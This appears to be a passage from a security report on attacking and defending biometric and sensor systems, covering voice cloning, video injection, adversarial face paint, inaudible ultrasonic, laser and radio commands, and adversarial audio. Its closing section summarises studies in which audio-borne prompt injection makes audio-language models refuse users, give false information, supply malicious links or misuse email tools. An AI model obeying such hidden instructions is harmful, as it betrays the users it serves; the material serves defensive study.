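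A stricter threshold would not solve this, because one high enough to reject most clones would also reject many employees. The clones' similarity scores averaged between 0.56 and 0.68, and two genuine recordings of one person typically score 0.6 to 0.8.

Hong and colleagues' summary refers to commercial verification systems, but these figures come from a model they trained themselves on public recordings. They also don't describe playing the clones through a loudspeaker to a microphone. The rates therefore apply most directly to audio fed directly into the system. An intruder at a door would also have to get past any check for a loudspeaker.

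A separate detector for synthetic speech had an equal error rate of 0.83 percent against familiar cloning systems. This is the error rate at the threshold where the detector accepts fakes as often as it rejects genuine speech. On 326 recordings that included speech from eight systems absent from its training, the rate rose to 24.8 percent. At that threshold, about a quarter of the fakes would pass and a quarter of the genuine speakers would be rejected. Background noise alone raised the rate to 16.2 percent. Training with added noise brought this down to 2.6 percent, but a supplier can't train a detector on cloning methods that don't exist yet.

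NIST's guidelines prohibit voice comparison for authentication. Existing voice readers could stay on internal doors for convenience, but the evidence does not support relying on them at an outside entrance.

### Video that never passed through the lens

A liveness check on video tests whether the pictures show a living person. An attacker can pass it by inserting a genuine recording of the employee, which shows her blinking and the pulse in her skin. Asking for random movements defeats an old recording, but an attacker using a live face swap can make the movements himself while software replaces his face with hers. *Face Deepfakes* (2025), a review of synthetic faces, concludes that such methods can imitate blinking and small muscle movements, and that they threaten online checks more than physical ones.

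The defence has to establish where the video came from. Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual camera detection*, studied web-based checks, in which an attacker can replace the phone's or computer's camera with software that imitates one. Their program requests changes to the camera's settings instead of analysing the picture. A physical camera usually needs time to adjust, while a virtual one may respond almost instantly or report a change that it has not made. They trained a model on such differences, using 30,000 genuine sessions and 2,812 attacks.

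| Virtual cameras accepted | Genuine users rejected |
|---|---|
| 10% | 14.6% |
| 1% | 68.3% |
| 0.1% | 91.7% |

The model rejects one genuine user in seven and misses one attack in ten, so it can only be a supporting signal, although Kurmankhojayev and colleagues call it effective and its false-positive rate low. They recommend it as one layer among several and say that a larger training set gave noticeably better results.

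A building's operator has an advantage over a website's because it owns the camera at the door. It can give that camera a cryptographic key and reject data from any other source. When a central server makes the comparison, NIST requires the system to authenticate the sensor or the device containing it before capture, and to send the data over a protected channel. These measures don't stop someone from holding a mask up to the genuine camera. When staff or visitors enrol from their own phones, the building's operator, like a website's, has to accept data from cameras it doesn't own.

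Certification also treats injection and presentation attacks separately. SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026) states that the European specification CEN/TS 18099 covers injection and leaves presentation attacks to ISO/IEC 30107. iBeta began testing products against the European specification in June 2026, and an ISO standard for injection is due in 2027, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026). Results are still scarce and come mainly from suppliers. iProov's *Injection Attack Resilience in Liveness* says that the company's product blocked every injection in 40 days of independent testing and rejected 1.3 percent of genuine users. A buyer whose supplier presents a liveness certificate should ask for separate evidence on injection.

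### Face paint in simulation and on people

In *Adversarial Camouflage* (March 2026), Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues described geometric designs that people can paint on their faces to avoid recognition. The search for a design resembles the one for patterned clothing, but it minimises the similarity between a painted face and other photographs of the same person. One design is meant to work on any face.

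In simulations, the researchers overlaid the most effective design on photographs, and average recognition accuracy fell to 29 percent. They then used an image generator to add the design more realistically to 92 pictures of 32 people. Ten recognition models averaged 26 percent accuracy on these pictures, compared with 88 percent on pictures with a random design.

Real paint had much less effect. The researchers painted 20 volunteers and took 1,120 photographs in five poses and at two distances, with and without paint. The ten models recognised unpainted volunteers 99.5 percent of the time, those with a random design 94.9 percent of the time, and those with the best computed design 80.2 percent of the time. With the best computed design, about one comparison in five failed, against three in four with the generated pictures. The models differed widely, with one recognising the painted volunteers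 49 percent of the time and another 97 percent.

The experiment used even lighting and same-day photographs, which made recognition easy, so the paint might work better in a dim lobby. Several volunteers could not unlock their phones while wearing the paint, which Borsukiewicz and colleagues attribute to the strict thresholds that phones probably use. A strict threshold keeps impostors out, but it also lets a smaller change to a face prevent a match.

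Face paint that prevents recognition does not help someone get through a door that opens only for recognised people. It can help a barred person get past a lobby camera that checks visitors against a list, because the system raises no alert for a face it fails to recognise. Reception staff would notice the paint, though, and Borsukiewicz and colleagues observe that covering the face is usually simpler and hides it better.

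### Adding a badge or a PIN

NIST allows biometrics only together with a physical authenticator, something the person carries. For a door, this could be a badge, and it reduces even accidental matches. A reader that works by face alone has to compare each arrival with all N enrolled employees, so the chance of at least one false match is approximately

P = 1 − (1 − FMR)ᴺ

If a face recognition system compares a stranger with all 500 employees, and its false match rate is one in 10,000 per comparison, he has a 4.9 percent chance of matching at least one of them. Liveness detection does not help, because the stranger is showing his own live face. If he has to present a badge first, the system compares him only with the badge's owner, and the chance falls to 0.01 percent.

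Requiring a badge also limits repeated attacks. Suppose a mask fools a face reader in 7 percent of attempts, the maximum NIST recommends, and the reader allows ten attempts before imposing a delay, the most NIST permits. If the attempts were independent, the intruder would have a 52 percent chance (1 − 0.93¹⁰) of getting in. The real figure is probably lower, because a mask that has failed once will often fail again, but it is still too high for a door with no other check. If the door also requires a badge, the intruder needs the employee's badge before trying the mask, and the building can cancel the badge when the employee reports it missing.

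A PIN protects against someone who finds or steals the badge. Ten random guesses at a four-digit PIN succeed only 0.1 percent of the time, although common choices such as 1234 make guessing easier. NIST recommends six digits and a list of forbidden PINs. But colleagues can watch each other type, and an employee can lend a friend both badge and PIN, which leaves the face check as the only part of the system that depends on who is standing at the door.

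The alternative for people the reader rejects needs the same care. If a guard opens the door for anyone who says the camera isn't working, an intruder doesn't need a mask. A badge with a PIN, or a guard who checks the visitor against a staff photograph, lets an employee with a disability in without making entry easier for everyone else.

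## Ultrasound, light and radio signals that sensors mistake for real input

Researchers have found ways to send voice commands to a microphone using ultrasound, laser light or radio interference. People nearby can't hear these commands, as they could a cloned voice played through a loudspeaker. Signals that a sensor responds to even though it wasn't designed to are called out-of-band signals, and related ones can blind a camera or change its picture. Silent commands matter most in buildings where a voice assistant can unlock a door or switch off a security camera.

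### How a microphone turns ultrasound into speech

Ultrasound is sound above about 20 kHz (20,000 vibrations per second), the upper limit of human hearing. It can affect a microphone's output even though the circuitry contains a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies before the converter turns the signal into numbers. This happens because the microphone and its amplifier distort strong signals before they reach the filter.

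An ideal amplifier multiplies its input x by a constant. A simple model of a real one adds a small squared term:

output = a₁x + a₂x²

Here a₁ is the intended amplification and a₂ is the strength of the distortion. Suppose that two ultrasonic loudspeakers play steady tones, one at 40 kHz and the other at 38 kHz. The input is x = cos A + cos B, with A = 2π × 40,000t and B = 2π × 38,000t, where t is the time in seconds. Squaring it gives

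x² = 1 + ½ cos 2A + ½ cos 2B + cos(A + B) + cos(A − B)

The four cosine terms have frequencies of 80, 76, 78 and 2 kHz. The filter removes the first three, so the recording contains a 2 kHz whistle that nobody in the room could hear.

To send speech, an attacker plays a single ultrasonic tone, the carrier, and varies its strength in step with the speech waveform V. AM radio works the same way. The input is now x = (1 + V) cos C, where cos C is the carrier, and its square is ½(1 + V)²(1 + cos 2C). After the filter has removed the part at twice the carrier frequency, what remains is

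(a₂/2)(1 + 2V + V²)

The 1 is a constant offset, which has no effect on audio. The 2V is the recovered speech, at its normal frequencies, and the speech recogniser processes it like any other command. The V² is a by-product that a defender can look for. It pushes the waveform to one side, because a square is never negative. It also adds frequencies that the speech did not contain, so a 400 Hz tone leaves a trace at 800 Hz. An attacker can shrink the trace by making V smaller, but this also weakens the speech. If V peaks at 0.5, the trace is a quarter as strong as the speech at that peak. If V peaks at 0.1, the trace is a twentieth as strong, but the speech is five times weaker than it was at 0.5.

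The squared term also shortens the range. If the ultrasound reaching the microphone is half as strong, the recovered speech is a quarter as strong. Sound pressure from a small source halves with each doubling of distance, and air also absorbs ultrasound, so the command fades much faster than ordinary speech.

*DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2017) tested the principle on the two main types of small microphone. Both produced a 2 kHz signal when exposed to an ultrasonic carrier that varied at 2 kHz.

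### Longer range without audible leakage

Zhang and colleagues then tried silent commands on 16 device models, including phones, laptops, a smartwatch, an Amazon Echo speaker and a car, with seven speech recognition systems. They worked in a laboratory with moderate background noise and counted a command as successful only if the device recognised every word. An iPhone 6 Plus woke up from 2 centimetres away but accepted no commands. The other 15 models accepted commands, nine of them only from within 40 centimetres. The longest distances were 165 centimetres for the Echo and 175 for an iPhone 4s. Two iPhone SEs with the same specification had maximum ranges of 30 and 21 centimetres, and ranges varied far more between models running the same assistant, so the range depends heavily on the microphone hardware.

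Background noise made the attack less reliable. At 20 centimetres, an Apple Watch recognised a silent command to turn on airplane mode every time with office noise, 80 percent of the time with café noise and 30 percent of the time with street noise. Those tests used bench equipment, while a portable transmitter built around a phone worked from up to 27 centimetres away.

An attacker can increase the range with more power, but loudspeakers distort strong signals too. The loudspeaker then produces its own squared term, and people in the room can hear the command, which limited the early attacks. In 2018, one team reduced this leakage by dividing the command's frequencies among 61 small loudspeakers, and its attack reached 7.62 metres. A later version of DolphinAttack with 40 loudspeakers reached 19.8 metres with an iPhone X but 10 metres with an iPhone SE. Both systems needed bulky power supplies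 and signal generators, which would be hard to carry into a lobby unnoticed.

Ning, He and colleagues (2025), in *A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials*, reduced the equipment to a device that fits in a travel bag. An acoustic metamaterial is a structure whose internal channels block some frequencies of sound and let others through. In this one, sound can take a straight path or a longer spiral one. When the paths differ in length by half a wavelength,

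ΔL = λ/2

the two waves emerge in opposition and cancel. The team shaped the channels so that audible leakage cancels while ultrasound passes. In simulation, the structure also concentrated the ultrasound by 11 decibels, which is about 3.5 times the pressure. Under the squared model, this makes the recovered speech about 12 times stronger.

The attack device succeeded 76 percent of the time on average at 8.85 metres against voice assistants from five companies. The team also ran 50 complete attack sequences, sending each command five times in a row, and 47 of the sequences succeeded. An attacker who repeats commands can therefore succeed more often than the single-command rate suggests. The team assumed that the attacker could imitate the owner's voice and that the owner wasn't looking at the target device, whose screen or lights may show that it has received a command.

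### Commands through a table

Ultrasound also travels through solids. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SUAD*, attached a small vibrating transmitter to the underside of a table and sent commands through the tabletop to a phone lying on it. An earlier attack of this kind, SurfingAttack, had paid little attention to dispersion, which means that different frequencies travel through a solid at different speeds. In a thin plate, the speed rises roughly with the square root of the frequency:

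v ∝ √f

In a table, a signal component with a 10 percent higher frequency travels about 5 percent faster, so over a long table the parts of a word arrive out of step and the word blurs. Liu and colleagues trained a speech generator to distort the command in the opposite way beforehand, using the distance to the phone and recordings of how each material changes sound.

On six phones, the method woke the assistant with a median success rate of at least 89.8 percent, compared with at most 74 percent for SurfingAttack. The median rate for carrying out commands was at least 82.8 percent. Both methods worked every time up to 55 centimetres. Depending on the table's material, the new method succeeded half the time at 113 to 158 centimetres, compared with 45 to 110 for SurfingAttack. With the stronger of two signals, success fell from 84 percent through 10 millimetres of wood to about 33 percent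 through 20. Loud background noise reduced the rate at 50 centimetres from 100 to 82 percent.

The training recordings covered the same table materials as the tests, so the figures don't show how well the method would work on an unfamiliar conference table. The attacker needs access to the room beforehand and about five seconds of the owner's speech. The transmitter also has to stay attached to the furniture, where a search can find it.

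### Voice checks and obstacles

A phone that accepts commands only in its owner's voice is harder to attack, because the attacker needs a suitable voice as well as a silent signal. But the early voice checks were weak. When Zhang and colleagues enrolled one synthetic voice with Apple's Siri, 35 of the 89 others they tried also woke it. In *Light Commands*, Sugawara, Cyr and colleagues (2020) found that the Apple and Google assistants checked the voice only for the wake phrase, such as "Hey Siri", and then accepted a command in any voice. For each of the four phones and tablets they tested, one of 18 stock synthetic voices was close enough to the enrolled one to pass.

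Shared smart speakers offered less protection. Recognition of individual voices was off by default, and even with it on, the speakers refused purchases from unknown voices but let them unlock doors. Some locks also required a spoken PIN, but one widely sold model didn't limit wrong guesses, so a program could try every four-digit code in 36 hours. Amazon's Alexa required the phone app after three wrong attempts, which would stop this guessing attack whatever signal carried the voice. The researchers reported their findings to the manufacturers in 2019, so current products may behave differently, but a building manager can easily test whether an unknown voice can unlock a door and whether the system limits wrong PIN attempts.

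Obstacles block airborne ultrasound more than they block speech. At 40 kHz the wavelength is less than a centimetre, compared with about 1.7 metres for a 200 Hz tone in a human voice. The longer waves bend around a laptop or a box that would leave an acoustic shadow in ultrasound. When Liu and colleagues put objects on the table between transmitter and phone, DolphinAttack's success rate fell as the objects grew larger. The same objects made little difference to commands sent through the tabletop.

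### Looking for traces of ultrasound

Software can look for the side effects that ultrasound leaves in a recording. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on ten recordings, and it correctly sorted the other 14 into genuine and injected speech. The result showed a detectable difference, but 14 recordings from one laboratory are weak evidence of how well the classifier would work on other devices.

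Differences between microphones are a serious problem for this approach. Ning, Wang and Tang (2025), in *MetaGuardian*, recorded the same attack command 30 times on several devices and measured three features that an established detector uses. The features differed between devices by 17, 22 and 81 percent, and the detector classified the attack as legitimate on some phones. The skew of the waveform, where the never-negative V² should show up, varied most. A supplier therefore has to calibrate such a detector for each microphone model.

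A device with several microphones can detect silent ultrasonic commands by comparing the microphones' signals. *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023), a survey, describes EarArray, which uses the fact that ultrasound fades faster over distance than audible sound. EarArray detected silent commands with 99 percent accuracy and found the attacker's direction with almost 98 percent accuracy. Many smart speakers already have several microphones, but manufacturers often block outside software from the raw audio, which prevents building operators from adding this kind of detector.

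Liu and colleagues also tested a defence that disrupts the command instead of detecting it. The phone continuously plays a quiet high-frequency signal. During an attack, the amplifier's squared term multiplies the two signals and moves the phone's interference down into the speech band, where it garbles the command. Without an attack, there is no second carrier to mix with, and the interference stays above the speech band. At 50 centimetres, the defence blocked more than 98 percent of attempts with each of three attacks, and the assistant still responded to normal speech. However, the signal is at 18 kHz, and Zhang and colleagues had avoided 18 to 20 kHz because children can hear it, so the defence could be a nuisance in a school.

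### How light produces a sound signal

Sugawara and colleagues sent commands with a laser whose brightness followed the waveform of recorded speech. If V is the speech and m is the depth of the variation, the light power is

P(t) = P₀(1 + mV(t))

The microphone's output was nearly proportional to the changes in brightness, so it contained the speech without a second conversion. A laser attack should therefore leave no strong V² trace, and a detector built to find ultrasound may miss it.

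The *Light Commands* researchers opened a microphone and aimed a tiny spot of light at its parts to find out where the light acted. Light on the amplifier chip produced the strongest signal, because light creates an electric current in a semiconductor. That signal disappeared when they covered the chip with opaque resin. Light on the diaphragm, the thin membrane that normally moves with sound, still produced a signal, and they suspected that the light made it vibrate. A later poster on *Light Commands* reports preliminary evidence that several such effects combine. A manufacturer that covers only the chip would therefore not fully protect the microphone from light.

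### A range of 25 or 110 metres

Published summaries give different ranges for the laser. Xiao and colleagues report up to 25 metres, while Liu and colleagues report 110 metres. The lecture slides *Sensor Security*, by Rampazzi, one of the original researchers, give more than 110 metres for a 5-milliwatt laser and more than 50 metres for a 60-milliwatt one, which would mean the weaker laser reached farther.

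For safety, Sugawara and colleagues tested the stronger laser in a closed 50-metre corridor and the weaker one in a 110-metre corridor. The attack still worked at the far end of both. They counted a distance as successful only if the device recognised each of four commands three times in a row.

| Target | 5 milliwatts | 60 milliwatts |
|---|---|---|
| Google Home and first-generation Echo Plus speakers | at least 110 m | at least 50 m |
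| EcoBee 4 thermostat | 70 m | at least 50 m |
| Google Home Mini speaker | not tested | 20 m |
| Three phones and a tablet | not tested | 5–20 m |

The 110-metre figure therefore applies to two sensitive speakers, with the microphone facing the beam, careful manual aiming from a tripod and fairly quiet surroundings. In the original paper, the Google Home Mini, which has cloth-covered microphones, recognised three of four commands most of the time at 25 metres but none at 27.

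In a more realistic test between two buildings, the team aimed the 5-milliwatt laser from a bell tower 75 metres away, through a closed double-glazed window, at a Google Home standing upright on a sill. The command worked even though wind made the beam wobble. However, the test took place at night, and the target stayed still in plain view. A phone that someone is carrying is much harder to hit, and its microphone needs more light.

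The laser needs a line of sight to the device, so moving a smart speaker away from the window removes most of the risk at no cost. An assistant could also ask a simple random question before unlocking a door. An attacker outside a closed window usually can't hear the question, but employees would have to answer it every time.

### Strong light at a camera

A camera is meant to respond to light, so the problem there is excess. Each point on the image sensor turns light into electric charge, up to a maximum. If g is the sensitivity and x is the amount of light, the reading y is

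y = min(gx, yₘₐₓ)

Suppose a camera's maximum pixel value is 255, and a person's dark jacket reads 80 while the wall behind it reads 120. A bright beam that adds 300 to each value would bring both to 255 and erase the person's outline. Better software cannot recover the outline from that image because the jacket and wall now have the same pixel value.

Xiao and colleagues classify saturating a sensor with light as a black-box attack, because every optical sensor has a limit to how much light it can measure. Cheap hand-held lasers have saturated sensors from more than 10 metres away, though keeping the beam on a small lens at that distance usually requires a fixed mount. A saturated picture is also easy to detect, because a large area stays at its maximum value, so the system can report a fault instead of an empty corridor. A second camera facing another way would still record the intruder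 unless he blinded that one too.

### Interference in the wiring

Every wire in a sensor can act as an antenna. A passing radio wave adds a small voltage to the one that the wire is supposed to carry. The effect is especially strong when the wire is about a quarter of a wavelength long:

L ≈ λ/4

A 10-centimetre wire responds well to waves about 40 centimetres long. Wire lengths and layouts differ between products, so an attacker generally has to study the same model first to find the frequencies that work.

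In a microphone circuit, the radio wave can carry speech in the same way as an ultrasonic carrier, and the amplifier's squared term recovers it. In a sensor that measures a steady voltage, such as many electronic thermometers, the constant term that did not matter for audio becomes the problem. A steady radio wave of amplitude A leaves an offset of

a₂A²/2

after filtering, and the device can report this as a change in temperature. In a camera, the brightness of each point travels as a voltage before the converter turns it into a number, so an added voltage makes that point lighter or darker. The camera reads its points in sequence, and interference that changes over time can therefore appear as stripes or a pattern across the picture.

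The converter provides another way in. It measures the voltage fₛ times a second, and a signal whose frequency f is too high for this rate appears at a false lower frequency:

fₐ = |f − k fₛ|

where k is the whole number nearest to f/fₛ. At 48,000 measurements a second, a 49 kHz signal looks exactly like a 1 kHz one. A filter in front of the converter should remove the high frequency, but real filters let some of a strong signal through.

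Interference can also arrive through the power cable or the ground wire. Xiao and colleagues point out that extra sensors do not help here, because the disturbance can reach all of them. Two thermometers may agree only because they share a disturbed power supply. A second sensor installed as a check should have a separate supply, such as a battery.

Tiny sensing elements are harder to disturb with radio waves than the longer wires around them. Xiao and colleagues suggest that disturbing parts measured in micrometres would require wavelengths almost as short as those of visible light. A small, highly integrated sensor may therefore resist radio interference well but still be vulnerable to a laser.

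### Comparing the routes

The table below uses Xiao and colleagues' practicality ratings, except that the laser's range and required knowledge come from Sugawara and colleagues.

| Route | Longest range | Equipment | Knowledge of the sensor | Hardware defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound at a microphone | about 20 m | under $100 to $10,000; hand-held to fixed | none | early filter, more linear amplifier |
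| Laser at a microphone | at least 110 m | $1,000–5,000; steady mount at long range | position of the opening | opaque light barrier |
| Strong light at a camera | over 10 m | can cost under $100; steady mount at long range | none | light shield, second camera |
| Radio waves at wiring | usually under 1 m | often over $5,000 and bulky | frequencies for that model | shielding, filters |
| Interference through cables | over 10 m along the cable | varies widely | frequencies for that circuit | better power regulation, isolation |

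Attacks that score high in one column of the table often score low in another. The long-range ultrasound systems are not the cheap, portable ones, and a handheld laser still needs a tripod to hit a microphone across a street. The scores also depend on the equipment researchers happened to build. Sugawara and colleagues built a cheaper version of theirs for a few hundred dollars, and the travel-bag device shows how quickly a trade-off between size and range can change.

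In an ordinary office, ultrasound is the most plausible way to feed a microphone false input, because an attacker doesn't need a line of sight from outside or have to study the particular sensor. Radio interference looks much less practical for a passing visitor, but it deserves more attention where someone could leave equipment next to a sensor or reach the building's wiring.

### Where a hardware defence has to act

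A filter protects against ultrasound only if it comes before the stage that distorts the signal. After that stage, the recovered speech has ordinary frequencies, and no filter can remove it without removing real speech too. Because the recovered speech comes from the squared term, an early filter that reduces the ultrasound to a tenth reduces the speech to a hundredth. A more linear amplifier helps less, because reducing a₂, the coefficient of the squared term, to a tenth reduces the speech only to a tenth.

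Zhang and colleagues found that the microphone itself also distorts ultrasound. An electronic filter after the microphone cannot remove that distortion, so the manufacturer has to design a microphone that responds less to ultrasound or put an acoustic barrier in front of it. The iPhone 6 Plus resisted their ultrasonic commands, which suggests that ordinary consumer hardware can be built this way. The later iPhone 7 Plus accepted commands from 18 centimetres away, so a buyer cannot assume that a newer model resists them better.

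A small plate or shutter inside the microphone can block a laser's straight path to the diaphragm while sound bends around it. Sugawara and colleagues found several such designs, which engineers had proposed mainly to protect microphones from sudden pressure. The barrier has to block infrared and ultraviolet as well as visible light. Comparing the signals from the device's microphones also helps, because sound reaches all of them while a narrow beam reaches only one. A wider beam could defeat this check by covering the whole device, and the team controlled a speaker with such a beam from about 10 metres.

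Metal shielding keeps many radio waves away from the wiring. Some circuits send the signal along a pair of wires and measure only the voltage difference between them, which cancels interference that affects both equally. Another method adds a dummy sensor, a copy of the circuit that picks up the same interference but doesn't respond to what the real sensor measures. If the dummy produces a signal, the real sensor's reading is suspect. For interference through the mains, a regulator keeps fluctuations in the supply from reaching the sensor.

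Manufacturers have to make most of these changes at the factory, and the changes involve compromises. A more sensitive microphone picks up quiet speech better but also responds to weaker interference, and shielding adds size and cost. Xiao and colleagues ask manufacturers to at least list known out-of-band responses in the datasheet, which would let buyers compare products before installing hundreds of them.

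### MetaGuardian's protection and its side effects

Ning, who led the work on the travel-bag attack, also helped design MetaGuardian, a 3D-printed resin cover that fits over the microphone of a phone or speaker already in use. Its three small cavities resonate with ultrasound and absorb its energy. Each cavity alone covers a narrow band, but placing them very close together makes them interact and widens the bands. In simulation, less than 15 percent of the ultrasound between 16 and 40 kHz got through. If that percentage refers to sound pressure, the recovered speech would fall to about 2 percent, because it scales with the square of the pressure. A separate coiled channel disrupts attack sounds in the audible range, and the opaque resin blocks light.

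Ning and colleagues tested the cover on five phones and four smart speakers with three silent attacks. It blocked every attempt at the attacks' published maximum ranges of 3.8, 7.62 and 19.8 metres. Those ranges are an easy test, since the 7.62-metre attack succeeds only half the time at that range even without a cover. At half a metre, a harder test, the cover still stopped more than 93 percent of attempts. If as many as 7 percent got through and the attempts were independent, an attacker who repeated a command five times would have about a 30 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Ning and colleagues argue that the equipment would be conspicuous from half a metre away, which is true of large loudspeaker arrays but less so of a device in a bag.

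The cover made more than 95 percent of the words in silent commands unrecognisable with 75 decibels of background noise, and more than 97 percent when volunteers walked with the phones. In the team's test of normal use, devices with the cover still recognised every ordinary command from synthetic voices and 20 volunteers. The test used only a few short commands, such as asking about the weather, so it does not show whether the cover affects long dictation or a quiet voice across a meeting room.

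To test the cover against lasers, the team shone a 60-milliwatt pointer at it from five angles and found that no light got through. This is good evidence that the material is opaque, but the team did not try to send a spoken command by laser to a protected device or test an attack through a table.

The cover is bulky and, by its designers' account, unattractive, and a speaker with several microphones needs several units. Blocking ultrasound can also disable features that depend on it, such as detecting a nearby person or a hand gesture. Because the cover's cavities have fixed sizes, an attacker may find an ultrasound frequency that it doesn't block, and it doesn't stop radio interference at all. For a voice-controlled door, disconnecting the lock from the assistant costs less than fitting covers and also stops silent commands from opening the door by any of these routes.

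## Audible sound that people and models hear differently

Silent commands exploit the microphone's hardware, but a perception model can also misinterpret a sound that the microphone recorded correctly. People nearby may take the sound for music, noise or an unfamiliar language, while the model transcribes a command or misses a breaking window.

### From sound to letters

A speech recogniser receives sound as a list of numbers, often 16,000 per second. DeepSpeech, an open-source recogniser, groups these into 50 frames per second and calculates how much energy each frame has in different frequency bands. A neural network then uses these measurements to estimate the probability of each letter, a space and a blank symbol for every frame.

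The software then merges repeated letters and deletes the blanks. If "–" is the blank, the frames "d d o – o r" become "d o – o r" and then "door". Many frame sequences lead to the same phrase, so the probability of a phrase t, given the sound x, is a sum over all of them:

P(t | x) = Σ_π Πᵢ yᵢ(πᵢ)

Here π is a frame sequence that reduces to t, and yᵢ(πᵢ) is the probability the network assigns to the symbol πᵢ in frame i. Training adjusts the network to make this sum large for the words someone spoke. An attacker can use the same calculation to adjust the sound until the sum is large for other words.

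### The 2018 attack on DeepSpeech

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, did this by searching for an added sound δ that minimises

‖δ‖² + c · ℓ(x + δ, t), where ℓ(x + δ, t) = −log P(t | x + δ)

The first term penalises audible change. The loss ℓ is small when the recogniser is likely to output the target transcript t, and the constant c sets the balance between the two terms. Carlini and Wagner also capped the peak level of δ and lowered the cap after each success until the search found no further solution. A listener may notice little because the change can push every frame slightly towards the target letter while staying much quieter than the speech.

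One test paired each of 100 recordings with ten wrong transcripts, and DeepSpeech produced exactly the target text for all 1,000 combinations. On average, the added sound peaked 31 decibels below the speech, at about a thirty-fifth of its amplitude. In the loudest cases, its amplitude was nearer a sixth of the speech's, which people would probably notice. The method also made DeepSpeech transcribe classical music as chosen phrases, though this took a somewhat louder change, and it made DeepSpeech output no text for speech.

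Carlini and Wagner had full knowledge of the DeepSpeech model and needed about an hour of computing for each example. They also gave the model the altered files directly, without using a loudspeaker or a microphone.

### Why a working file can fail in a room

When a loudspeaker plays the file, the microphone picks up the direct sound, then weaker copies that have bounced off the walls and furniture. The recording is

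r = h ∗ (x + δ) + w

where w is noise and h is the room's impulse response, the pattern of echoes that a single click would produce. The symbol ∗ stands for convolution, which adds up the delayed copies. The loudspeaker and microphone also weaken some frequencies more than others. Together, these effects can destroy a finely adjusted change while leaving ordinary speech intelligible.

Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, therefore included the room in the search, much as designers of printed patterns include tilts and folds:

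minimise E[ ℓ(h ∗ (x + δ) + w, t) ] + ε‖δ‖

E averages over random noise and 615 impulse responses recorded in different places, and ε weights the penalty on loudness. The team hid three short phrases in two music clips and played them to DeepSpeech in a meeting room from about half a metre away. For every combination of phrase and clip, they found a version that worked ten times out of ten, both through a loudspeaker and over a radio broadcast.

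These perfect scores probably overstate reliability, because the team used the same trials to pick the successful versions from hundreds of candidates. A version that works nine times in ten would pass all 20 plays about 12 percent of the time. The added sounds were also much louder than in the file attack, ranging from about a twentieth of the music's power in the quietest version to almost equal power in the loudest.

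In an online listening test with 25 people per clip, 32 to 56 percent noticed something abnormal, such as fuzzy music or a bad phone line. Nobody heard the hidden phrase, and even with eight phrases to choose from, at most two people per clip picked the right one.

The physical attack remains difficult against newer recognisers. Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, optimised a sound over more than 700 simulated rooms, then played it ten times from a portable loudspeaker to a laptop. The recogniser, Wav2Vec2, produced the exact target text four times. Without the simulated rooms, the attack never succeeded and more than 90 percent of the speech sounds were wrong. The best version was still audible as noise, and attempts to make it quieter took rapidly increasing computation.

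### Attacks that carry over between recognisers

Ruining a transcript is easier than making it contain particular words. *Muting Whisper* (2024) describes a single 0.64-second sound that makes OpenAI's speech recogniser, Whisper, output nothing when placed before almost any speech. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (Shen, 2025) points out that most other attacks need a different added sound for each recording.

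Keeping a company's speech recogniser private may give little protection if the company built it from a public one. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) used public models, including two versions of Whisper, to compute sound to add to speech. They computed it without querying the private versions they were targeting, which had been trained further in Polish, Portuguese or Arabic. The added sound raised the private versions' average word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken, from 16.4 to 92.6 percent. It had at most about one five-hundredth of the speech's power.

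These were changes to the digital waveform, and they garbled the text instead of inserting a chosen command. The result matters most for uploaded recordings and transcription services, where an attacker can supply the file. Buyers also have reason to ask which public model a product is based on.

### Instructions hidden in speech and music

An audio-language model takes in sound together with a written or spoken request, and can answer questions about a recording or operate other software. Some products first transcribe the speech and pass the text to a language model. Others process the sound directly, so an instruction hidden in the background can influence the answer without appearing in a transcript.

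In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in speech, everyday sounds and music. They shaped each change to resemble room echo, so the result sounded like an ordinary recording made in a reverberant place. They optimised each sound over 100 user requests and tested it with 100 others. Across 13 models, average success rates for the different kinds of misbehaviour were 79 to 96 percent. The attack succeeded much less often on one older model, SpeechGPT, at 15 to 42 percent.

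The team then sent sounds computed on downloadable models to three commercial services from Microsoft and Mistral:

| Induced behaviour | Microsoft Phi-4-Multimodal | Mistral Voxtral-Mini | Mistral Voxtral-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing the user's request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| Giving false information | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Supplying a malicious link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Misusing a tool, such as email | 58% | 65% | 41% |

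These rates measure how well successful attacks carry over, since Chen and colleagues sent only sounds that had already worked on their own computers. The drop for Voxtral-Small is informative because they had computed the sounds sent to it on Voxtral-Mini, which has the same audio encoder but a different language model. They sent the audio to the services as data and did not test phones, smart speakers or complete meeting products.

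An attacker can also speak an instruction while the user is talking, without computing any changes to the audio for a particular model. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Piggybacking on Perception*, mixed such instructions with user speech and tested 11 models in a simulated environment with tools. They disguised the instructions in ten ways, two of them ultrasonic. The attacks' average success rate was 49 percent, and the highest was 69 percent, against Gemini 3 Pro. Without the ultrasonic methods, these figures fall to 43 and 64 percent.

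A low rate of following injected instructions did not always mean good security. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite followed only 27 percent of them, but it completed only 42 percent of ordinary requests even when there was no attack. Users may notice that something has gone wrong, because the attacks cut the average completion rate for their own requests from 76 to 25 percent.

Liu and colleagues also played the mixtures through loudspeakers. At half a metre, average success fell from 69 percent with the source facing the device to 28 percent at a right angle. An instruction in a foreign language worked in 10 of 12 single trials with three models at distances of two to five metres. The attack can therefore work across a room, but 12 trials are too few to establish how often. In a separate study with 20 volunteers and a commercial phone, the volunteers often noticed speech in a dialect or foreign language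 without understanding the request.

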